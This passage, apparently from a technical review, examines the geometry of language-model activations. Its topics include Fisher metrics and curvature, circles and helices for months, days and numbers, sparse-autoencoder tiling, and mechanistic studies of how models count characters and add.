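Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives its form for the last layer. Let h be the activation as it enters the unembedding matrix U, and let uₜ be the row of U for token t. The score, or logit, of token t is uₜ·h plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pₜ. The gradient of log pₜ is uₜ − ū, where ū is the average of the rows weighted by their probabilities. The Fisher metric is the expected product of this gradient with itself:

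G = Σ pₜ (uₜ − ū)(uₜ − ū)ᵀ = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U

The squared length of a step is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the current probabilities. A step that raises every logit equally has zero length, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. For an earlier layer, we would also multiply by the derivatives of the layers in between.

With only two possible tokens, the formula for the squared length of a small step simplifies to p(1 − p) ds², where s is the difference between their logits and p is the probability of the first token. Adding up the steps gives a distance of 2 arcsin √p − π/2 from the point where both tokens are equally likely.

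| Probability p | Logit difference s | Weight p(1 − p) | Distance from p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 1.37 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 1.51 |

The distance never exceeds π/2, however large the logit difference becomes. This metric varies greatly from point to point, but the space is still flat because every one-dimensional space is flat.

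The space of probability distributions over three tokens is intrinsically curved under the Fisher metric. If we give each distribution the coordinates 2√p₁, 2√p₂ and 2√p₃, their squares add up to 4, so the distributions lie on a sphere of radius 2. Fisher distances are distances along this sphere, which has a curvature of 1/4. This holds even for a model whose activations fill a flat plane and whose logits are linear in the activation. Intrinsic curvature under the Fisher metric therefore isn't evidence that a network has learned a curved representation, unless researchers first account for the curvature that comes from the probabilities alone.

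Mabrok notes that the metric also collapses when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Two activations that both give "the" a probability close to 1 are almost zero distance apart, even if they lead to quite different sentences. The Fisher metric at the last layer measures well how a step affects the next token, but a safety researcher may care more about information that affects only later tokens.

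### Distortion ratios in language-model activations

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, use a pullback metric to test the linear representation hypothesis. They collected activations for prompts about four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction). For each concept they trained several VAEs on activations from one layer and combined their pullback metrics. They then drew 500 random pairs of activations and computed

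R = geodesic distance / |z₁ − z₂|

where z₁ and z₂ are the encoded activations. In their account, values of R near 1 would indicate a Euclidean space. They found many values well above 1, with different distributions for different concepts, and concluded that the linearity hypothesis fails for these activations.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two distances have different units. The geodesic distance measures changes in activations, while |z₁ − z₂| measures changes in latent coordinates. Suppose the decoder is linear, with f(z) = Bz for some matrix B. Its geodesics are straight lines, and R is |B(z₁ − z₂)|/|z₁ − z₂|, the factor by which B stretches the direction z₁ − z₂. If B stretches one latent axis by 10 and leaves another unchanged, R ranges from 1 to 10 depending on direction, without any curvature.

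This stretching is expected because VAE training pushes the latent coordinates towards a standard normal distribution, whatever the scale of the data. If activations for power-seeking prompts are more spread out than those for corrigibility prompts, the decoder has to stretch more, and R goes up. Raval and colleagues say R would be near 1 if the space were linear and "isometric", meaning that the decoder preserves lengths, but the linear representation hypothesis doesn't require a VAE to preserve lengths.

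The ratio can also miss a real bend. If the latent coordinate for the weekday circle is the angle in radians, R is exactly 1 for every pair of days. Dividing instead by the straight-line distance between the decoded points, |f(z₁) − f(z₂)|, puts both distances in the same units:

| Example | R | Geodesic / decoded straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder, along the stretched axis | 10 | 1 |
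| Linear decoder, diagonal step | 7.1 | 1 |
| Linear decoder, along the other axis | 1 | 1 |
| Weekday circle, Monday to Thursday | 1 | 1.38 |

Raval and colleagues found that, on synthetic data from spheres, R rose as the spheres became more tightly curved. So curvature can raise R, but the linear example shows that R can also be high without it.

The metric in the paper's main text includes the uncertainty term, but the one in its appendix just averages JᵀJ over the VAEs and adds a small constant. This average doesn't penalize disagreement between decoders. For example, two decoders whose outputs differ by a constant 10 have the same derivatives, so they give the same metric as two decoders that agree perfectly. When the uncertainty term is included, it can lengthen geodesics even if the mean output is linear.

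A test for bending would therefore leave out the uncertainty term and use the corrected ratio. That ratio is 1 for any linear decoder, and a value above 1 would mean that the decoder's surface bends, though the bending could be purely extrinsic, as with the weekday circle. To test for intrinsic curvature alone, researchers could compute geodesic distances within small groups of neighbouring points, where loops can't interfere, and look for negative eigenvalues as Shao and colleagues did. A linear decoder or a rolled sheet of paper would produce none, apart from numerical error.

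Both tests need a control, because a VAE can learn a slightly bent surface from noise. Researchers could draw random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, train new VAEs on them and repeat the measurements. Only a difference between the results for the real and random points would be evidence of curvature in the activations. Even without such a difference, a curved method might work well for steering, which is a separate question about the model's behaviour.

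### Low local curvature

Mabrok reports a seemingly opposite finding. He ran Wikipedia passages through six older models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured about 1,800 activations per layer. For each activation, he took its nearest neighbours and computed the share of their variance that lay outside the few directions in which they varied most. On a flat surface that share would be zero. It was around 10⁻⁵ at all layers, and Mabrok concludes that the activations lie on a smooth surface that is nearly flat locally.

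This estimate uses Euclidean lengths to measure departure from a flat plane, so it concerns extrinsic curvature. The paper develops the Fisher metric at length but doesn't use it for this estimate, so the values don't measure intrinsic curvature under that metric, which even a linear model can have.

A large bend is also possible when the share of leftover variance is small. When 1,800 points are spaced evenly around a circle and each is compared with its three nearest neighbours on either side, the share is about 0.00001, the same size as in the language models. The share is small because each short piece of the circle is nearly straight, even though the points go all the way round.

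Real activations are harder to interpret than this. Mabrok estimates that they vary in up to about 20 dimensions, depending on the layer, and 1,800 points are very sparse in 20 dimensions. A grid with two points along each dimension would need more than a million. A point's nearest neighbours may therefore be far away, and the leftover share could be small because a few directions have very large variance, not because the surface is flat. The leftover share also depends on how many directions the calculation keeps, since any set of neighbours fits exactly with enough of them.

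The high ratios from Raval and colleagues and the low values from Mabrok come from different models and prompts, but they wouldn't conflict even if they came from the same ones. For example, a linear decoder that stretches its latent space tenfold has a ratio of 10 and no leftover variance.

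## What curved shapes do trained language models contain, and why?

Most reports of curved shapes in language models come from studying a single concept, such as the months, rather than fitting a metric to a whole layer. Researchers collect the activations for each value of the concept and look at how those points are arranged. They have found circles and open curves, which have only extrinsic curvature, and a sphere. Word statistics in the training text can explain many of these shapes, so finding one is weak evidence about what the model does with it.

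### Circles, curves and a sphere

Engels and colleagues found circles without choosing the concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Then they plotted the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's plot, and the months lay in order around a circle in another's.

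Engels and colleagues count a circle as a single two-dimensional feature because each coordinate constrains the other. They would count latitude and longitude as two one-dimensional features, since those can vary independently. They scored 1,000 groups of directions from GPT-2 Small on how poorly each one splits into simpler parts, and the groups for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28. They found few other groups they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

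The years of the twentieth century also looked roughly circular in their plots. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the same activations in three dimensions and saw an open curve from 1900 to 1999. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves for temperature and age, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with hue changing around the bowl.

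In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They gave the models 25 unfinished sentences about what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. A linear probe trained on the other objects then predicted each object's position on the celestial sphere from the activations. In six of the models, the probe explained up to 65–85% of the variance in position, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. When the sentences were about other subjects, such as an object's age or discoverer, the map almost vanished from the leading components.

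The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When asked directly for coordinates, it located over 70% of the objects to within one degree, so a model can give accurate positions even if this map is hard to find in its activations.

| Concept | Shape | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days, months | Circle | GPT-2 Small, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 | Engels and colleagues |
| Years 1900–1999 | Open curve | GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | Modell and colleagues |
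| Dates, colours | Loop | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | Modell and colleagues |
| Temperature, age | Curve | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Night sky | Sphere | Six models, including Mistral Large 2 | Berdnikov and Liokumovich |

Other researchers have found helices for numbers and a curve for the number of characters in a line. The next section covers these shapes and how models use them. But an ordered quantity doesn't always produce a simple curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three small models. One-dimensional curves appeared when the model could compute the value from the token alone. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract the value from the meaning of the text, the shapes had more dimensions or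 no clear form.

### Testing one shape against another

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compare candidate shapes numerically instead of judging plots by eye. For each shape, they specify how far apart each pair of values should be. If dates lie on a circle, for instance, two dates separated by a fraction δ of a year should be 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) apart. On a line the distance is δ, and for separate clusters it is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters.

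They then look for a matrix W that projects the activations into three dimensions with distances as close as possible to these targets. A flexible projection can fit almost any shape to the data it was trained on, so they score it on activations that were held back. The score, called stress, is

S = Σ ( |W(xᵢ − xⱼ)| − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

where xᵢ and xⱼ are two activations and dᵢⱼ is their target distance. The shape with the lowest stress wins.

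Tiblias and colleagues gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families prompts that describe three people doing something at different times and end with a question about them. When the question was who did it first, the dates formed a circle in the models' representations at the end of the prompt. When it was who was born in a particular season, the same kinds of dates formed clusters. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that models adapt the shape to the task, and the clusters do suit a question about seasons. But the circle suits its question poorly, because deciding who came first within a year requires a line with 1 January and 31 December at opposite ends, and a circle puts them next to each other. This suggests that the shape partly reflects how people write about dates, whatever the task.

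Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, so the step from a day to a week was about as long as the step from a month to several months. Tiblias and colleagues note that the durations they tested were spaced logarithmically, which may have produced the result.

The stress scores of different shapes were often close, so the data were resampled 500 times to test whether one shape consistently ranked first. Resampling the same data many times can make even a tiny difference statistically significant, so a shape that consistently ranks first may fit only slightly better than the second.

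Adding noise to the projected dimensions at the date's token also lowered the model's accuracy. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore uses the information in the projected dimensions. But noise destroys that information whatever its shape, so the experiment doesn't show that the circle itself matters.

### What distance along a curve means

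Modell and colleagues offer a theory of how a curve's geometry relates to the concept it represents. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates. The theory makes two assumptions:

1. Each value has its own direction in representation space, and nearby values have nearby directions. A cyclic concept then gives a closed loop, and a timeline gives an open curve.
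2. For values that are close together, the cosine similarity of their directions depends only on the distance d between the values. It equals g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases from g(0) = 1.

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A small step d in the concept therefore has squared length

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

in representation space. Every small step is stretched by the same constant, √(−2g′(0)), and so is the length of any path made of small steps. On the ideal weekday circle, the cosine similarity is cos(2πd/7) and the constant is 2π/7, or 0.90 per day. The result also covers contorted curves. Distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, even where straight-line distance is not.

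To test this, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. For dates of the year, these distances correlated at 0.97 with distances on the calendar. For years in GPT-2 Small, calendar distances did not fit because recent years were too far apart in the model's representations. The correlation was 0.99 once they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using the year GPT-2 came out. On that scale, the gap between 1990 and 1999 is 4.7 times the gap between 1900 and 1909. They chose this scale after the first one failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. For text embeddings, the theory fitted only when they kept just the first few principal components.

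### How word counts make a circle

This theory assumes that similarity reflects distance but doesn't explain why it should. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to which words appear near each other. Let R be how often two words occur close together, divided by how often they would by chance. Earlier work showed that simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate

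M = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1)

This is zero for unrelated words, and 1 for words that appear together three times as often as chance predicts.

Now suppose M for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. The 12-by-12 matrix of these values is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

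To find its principal components, we need its eigenvectors, which are the patterns that the matrix only rescales. Take a wave that goes through k cycles a year, with the value cos(2πkm/12) in month m, and write C(d) for the similarity at an interval of d months. Multiplying the matrix by the wave gives

Σ C(d) cos(2πk(m − d)/12) = cos(2πkm/12) Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12) + sin(2πkm/12) Σ C(d) sin(2πkd/12)

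where the sums run over all twelve intervals. The last sum is zero because similarity is the same forwards and backwards in time, so each positive term has a matching negative one. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a number, λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12), which is its eigenvalue. The same argument works for the sine wave, with the same eigenvalue. Sines and cosines therefore come in pairs, and each pair traces a circle.

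For example, suppose the similarity is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation, down to 1/64 at six months.

| Cycles per year, k | Eigenvalue | Number of components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 2 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% |

The constant pattern, k = 0, disappears when we subtract the average. The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue because similarity falls smoothly with distance. In a plot of the first two components, the months lie in order on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The third component rises and falls twice around the circle. If x and y are the coordinates on a circle of radius 1, the third component is proportional to x² − y², the equation of a saddle. Researchers call the resulting shape a "Pringle", after the crisp. But the months lie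 only on a closed curve, so they don't have a saddle's intrinsic curvature.

Real text comes close to this ideal. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted words in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variance in M. The median angle between neighbouring months was 31 degrees in the first two components and 66 degrees in the next two, against predictions of 30 and 60. Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in embeddings from 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a much more complex model.

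The circle does not depend on months appearing near other months. Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words that follow the seasons, such as "ski" and "beach", fix the months' positions. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, as expected if the seasons link the months.

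### Arcs, ripples and spheres

Years don't wrap round, so their similarity matrix is not circulant. The components are still waves, but they no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. Karkada and colleagues solved the case where similarity falls exponentially with the interval, which fits the Wikipedia counts well. Let x run from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last. If similarity falls slowly over the whole period, the first three components are close to

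sin(πx/2), cos(πx) and sin(3πx/2)

with sizes in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3. The first rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest. The second is low at both ends and high in the middle, and since cos(πx) = 1 − 2 sin²(πx/2), plotting it against the first gives a parabola. Later components oscillate faster and add ripples to this arch. A plain timeline therefore becomes a bent, rippled curve, although nothing about the concept is bent.

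Linear probes for the year work for the same reason. In this idealised case, the first component alone explains 98.6% of the variance in the year. We would therefore expect a probe to succeed from smooth similarity alone, whether or not the model uses a timeline for anything else.

Real curves also reflect quirks of the text and its tokenization. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. Gemma splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations despite being a century apart.

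An exponential fall-off conflicts with the second assumption of Modell and colleagues, because for small steps the similarity drops in proportion to d, not d². Halving d then shortens the straight-line distance between two representations only by a factor of √2, so the curve's total length keeps growing as we add points in between. Keeping only the slow waves removes this roughness, which may be why their theory needed a low-dimensional projection.

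Storan and colleagues extend the argument to other symmetries, including those of a sphere. If the similarity of two stars' activations depends only on the angle between the stars in the sky, the components are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves. The first three are the ordinary x, y and z coordinates, and later ones vary more rapidly across the sphere. In Mistral Large 2, the leading components of the sky activations appear in this order. A smooth surface with this symmetry would have positive intrinsic curvature, unlike the circles and arcs. However, the angle between two objects explained only 49% of the variance in the similarity of their activations, so the symmetry is only approximate.

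To see whether text could be the source, Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which word counts correlated with positions in the sky. Embeddings built from those four matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for the language model. Some of the match is unsurprising because they had picked the books for this correlation. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would be enough to match the model's score.

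Modell and colleagues point out that bending makes a representation more useful to later layers, which begin with linear operations, so statistics in the text may not be the only reason for the curves. A linear operation on points along a straight line can compute only a quantity that rises or falls steadily with the year, but on the arch it can also compute one that peaks in the middle, which would help a model pick out the 1950s. The two explanations are compatible, but the statistical one has so far made more precise predictions.

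### What a clean circle does not show

The months in a table of word embeddings form the same circle as those in a language model, even though the table performs no calculations. The circle is therefore not evidence of an algorithm, such as one that adds months by rotating around it. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it did about as well as guessing when Engels and colleagues gave it questions such as what day is two days from Monday. It got 8 out of 49 right, where guessing would get 7. On similar questions about months, it got 10 out of 144 right, where guessing would get 12.

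A plot of two components also leaves out any structure in the others. In the worked example, the perfect circle contains only 44% of the variance. Modell and colleagues replotted the Mistral 7B circles in three dimensions and found that they also rise and fall along the third. Engels and colleagues usually plotted the second and third components because those showed the circle most clearly. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, and they suggest that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone.

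Points can also form a ring without the positions between them meaning anything. Word statistics determine where the seven days lie, but not whether the positions between them have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Monday's activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced small shifts of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", had effects of similar size. Almost all the variation due to the time of day lay outside the plane of the circle.

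A useful control would be to build word embeddings from similar text and compare their shape with that of the model's representations. Word counts alone can explain any structure the two share, so the differences are more informative. For example, "May" sits off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it returns to the circle when the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

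### One curve, many dictionary directions

Sparse autoencoders are among the main tools for finding concepts in a model without deciding in advance what to look for. Their dictionaries consist of single directions, so they fit poorly with curved features. A circle lies in a plane, so a few directions that are active together could reconstruct all of it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Alternatively, each direction could cover one stretch of the curve, which is called tiling.

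Training favours tiling because it rewards using few directions at a time. Suppose only one direction may be active for each point on a circle of radius 1 centred on zero. With seven evenly spaced directions, a point halfway between two neighbouring directions is 26 degrees from each, and the closest reconstruction has an error of 0.43. With 28 directions, the largest error is 0.11. A bigger dictionary can therefore always reduce the error by cutting the curve into smaller pieces.

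Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. None captured the curves compactly. Rebuilding a curve took many more directions than the dimensions it occupies, and the directions overlapped. The researchers call this mixed result dilution. When the curve represented calendar years, some directions responded to a decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years. Someone who inspected only one of these directions would have no reason to suspect a timeline. A safety monitor that tracked a single direction could likewise miss most values of a curved concept.

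To reassemble a curve from its pieces, researchers have to work out which directions belong to it. Engels and colleagues clustered directions by the angle between them. This can fail because directions for distant parts of a curve need not be similar. On an ideal weekday circle, for example, the directions for Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The days between can still link them into one group if neighbouring days overlap enough.

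Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which directions are active at the same time. They set sᵢ to 1 if direction i is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each direction is active. The couplings Jᵢⱼ describe the direct relation between two directions, after allowing for all the others. They are positive for directions that are active together, as in capture, and strongly negative for directions that replace one another along a curve. Grouping directions by strong couplings of either sign should therefore find a curve in both cases.

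In a small comparison of five measures, with three directions for each concept, the couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated colours, days and temperature most clearly. The angle between directions failed to separate them. The method also recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still describe regrouping as an unreliable workaround until there are tools that search for curved features directly.

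### What survives of the linear representation hypothesis

These shapes refute the strong version of the hypothesis, as the first section explained for the weekday circle. Bhalla et al. propose a more general version, in which an activation is a sum of points, one from the feature manifold of each active concept. If every manifold is a ray from zero, this reduces to the original hypothesis. Engels et al. and Modell et al. use similar definitions, in which each concept has its own small subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. All three keep the idea that concepts combine by addition.

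Experiments by Gupta and colleagues support this for weekdays. They took about 33,000 short excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day, and replaced that day with each of the other six. In the plane of the circle, the activations for any one day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. But different contexts mostly moved all seven days together. Subtracting the average of the seven versions of each excerpt reduced the spread to 0.23, so this shared shift accounted for about 87% of the squared spread. A vector for the context plus a vector for the day is therefore a good approximation of the activation.

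They also found evidence that distance from the centre represents strength. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the ray for one of the two days. As the day became less certain, the activation moved inwards along that ray rather than around the circle to a point between the two days. It was 21–27% closer to the centre when the days were equally likely.

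The size of each concept's subspace is less clear. In the worked example, the twelve months occupy 11 dimensions, the most that twelve points can, and the first two account for less than half of the variance. Whether the other nine matter depends on which of them the model's later layers use.

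## Do models compute with these shapes?

Models compute with some of the shapes found in their activations, but not always with the ones that look most relevant to the task. A ring of months can arise from word statistics alone, so finding one doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers test this by changing the activations or tracing how later parts of the network process them. Apart from a few straight or unevenly spaced arrangements, the shapes in this section have only extrinsic curvature.

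### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed positive case. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, lines wrap at 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. A space and "aluminum." would add ten more, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number were 50 instead of 13, the next word would be "tin", which fits. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths to track its position in the line.

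Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's early-layer activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a long, twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. As with the years in the last section, a linear probe predicted the count well despite the bends (R² = 0.985).

Two interventions tested whether the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Deleting it from the activations made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. The researchers also changed the represented count by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the swap to the six dimensions.

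The swap shows that the model reads the count from this subspace. It doesn't show that the curve matters, because the swap could work just as well if the 150 averages were scattered at random. The evidence that the curve matters comes from the next step, where the model compares the count with the line width.

Each head in an attention layer has its own matrices for computing queries and keys. The activation at each line break encodes the width of the line before it, on a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose matrices turn the count curve relative to the width curve, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before this step, matching counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the best-aligned pairs had a similarity close to 1, while a random head in the same layer produced almost no alignment. Because attention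 depends only on dot products, where the similarity peaks matters more than its exact value.

### Why bending the curve helps

A simplified version shows why this comparison needs a bend. Suppose a count of i characters lies at angle ωi on a circle of radius 1, and a line width of w lies at angle ωw. If a head rotates the count by a further angle ωε, the dot product is

cos( ω(w − i − ε) )

The dot product depends only on w − i, the number of characters remaining, and is largest when ε characters remain. One rotation therefore works for every line width. If counts and widths were single numbers, the dot product would be proportional to i × w, which keeps rising as the line gets longer and has no peak near the end.

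Further bends in the curve help to tell neighbouring counts apart. If 150 counts are evenly spaced around one circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. Six dimensions have room for three circles. If the counts go around them once, twice and three times respectively, and we shrink the circles equally so that each count's vector still has length 1, neighbours are 0.090 apart, more than twice as far. To get the same spacing along a straight line from zero, the vector for 150 would need a length of about 13.6. Transformers rescale activations before each layer, which largely removes such differences in length.

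The comparison also becomes sharper with more circles. With one circle, the dot product stays above 0.9 until the count is about 11 characters from the best match, while with three it drops below 0.9 after 5 characters. The drawback is a set of smaller peaks at other distances. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in the model.

A single boundary head still can't determine how many characters remain, because its response is similar on either side of its peak. One head responded about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model combines several heads with peaks at different distances, and their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values.

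Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. This lets a flat boundary separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time. The model can therefore make the final decision almost linearly, even though it compares the two quantities on strongly bent curves.

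The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the heads that count characters also respond to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. These results are good evidence that they found the right heads, but they don't test the shape of the curve. The study covers one task in one model, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an existence proof, not a general recipe.

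### Adding numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix multiplied by nine values: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one value of T, the points form an ordinary helix, circling as they move along a line, and with all four they form a helix in more dimensions.

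A number's position on each circle gives its remainder after division by T. To add 6 and 8 on the circle with T = 10, we add their angles, 216 and 288 degrees. The total is 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 4. On the circle with T = 100, the angles add up to 50.4 degrees, the position of 14. That circle would be enough if the model could read it precisely, but 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so the circle with T = 2, where they are on opposite sides, helps to distinguish them.

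To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, then replaced that number's activation with the fitted value for a. The scores below show how much this raised the logit of the correct answer for a, at the best layer. The helix, the polynomial and the principal components each used nine values.

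| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserved more of the information the models use than other fits of the same size. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order didn't do this, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. This is much better evidence for a particular shape than swapping averages. But the helix did worse than the principal components on the last three tasks, which suggests that the models also use other information about numbers.

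Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by rotation. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for a + b, which later layers convert into an answer. (An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.) The combining step could use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

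but they couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. They show that the inputs and the output have the right form, while the operation between them remains a hypothesis. The evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, divides the work differently, with MLPs mainly estimating the size of the answer and attention layers mainly computing remainders.

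### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The model also has a circle of months, and if a model can add by rotating number circles, we might have expected it to answer by moving halfway round that circle.

They first located where the model does the calculation. For each quantity, such as the starting month, they trained a small subspace so that copying its contents from one prompt to another changed the answer as if that quantity had changed. At the last token, the starting month and the number of months to add were both available just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, replacing the starting month had the intended effect far less often, but the answer itself could now be replaced. The same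 happened for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

Probes detected no circle for the answer at the last token in layer 18. They found one there only from layers 22 to 25, whereas they found the circle for the starting month at its own token throughout the network. The probes searched only the five leading principal components, so they could have missed a faint circle in layer 18. Patching between tasks gives more direct evidence.

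When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. The success rate was at least 40% across months, weekdays and hours.

Feucht and colleagues also patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem. The model then tended to output 14, and never a month. Over 60% of these interventions gave the expected sum, if we count answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They suggest that these higher answers occur because the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit when it works with months.

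This second experiment shows that the model doesn't represent the result only on the month circle. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would share a point on a circle of twelve months, but after patching the model gave different numbers for them. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, patching often showed that it had computed the right sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

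The model's errors fit the same explanation. Rotation around the month circle would treat "four months after January" and "four months after November" alike, but accuracy drops once the sum passes the end of the cycle:

| Sum before conversion | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| In the third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

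### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced most of layer 18's addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping these 28 and setting the layer's other neurons to zero left accuracy at 86%. Almost all the neurons they identified for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28.

The neurons form clusters for remainders after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None of these divisors matches the cycle lengths in the questions, which are 7, 12 and 24. Two neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even, and setting only those two to zero shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

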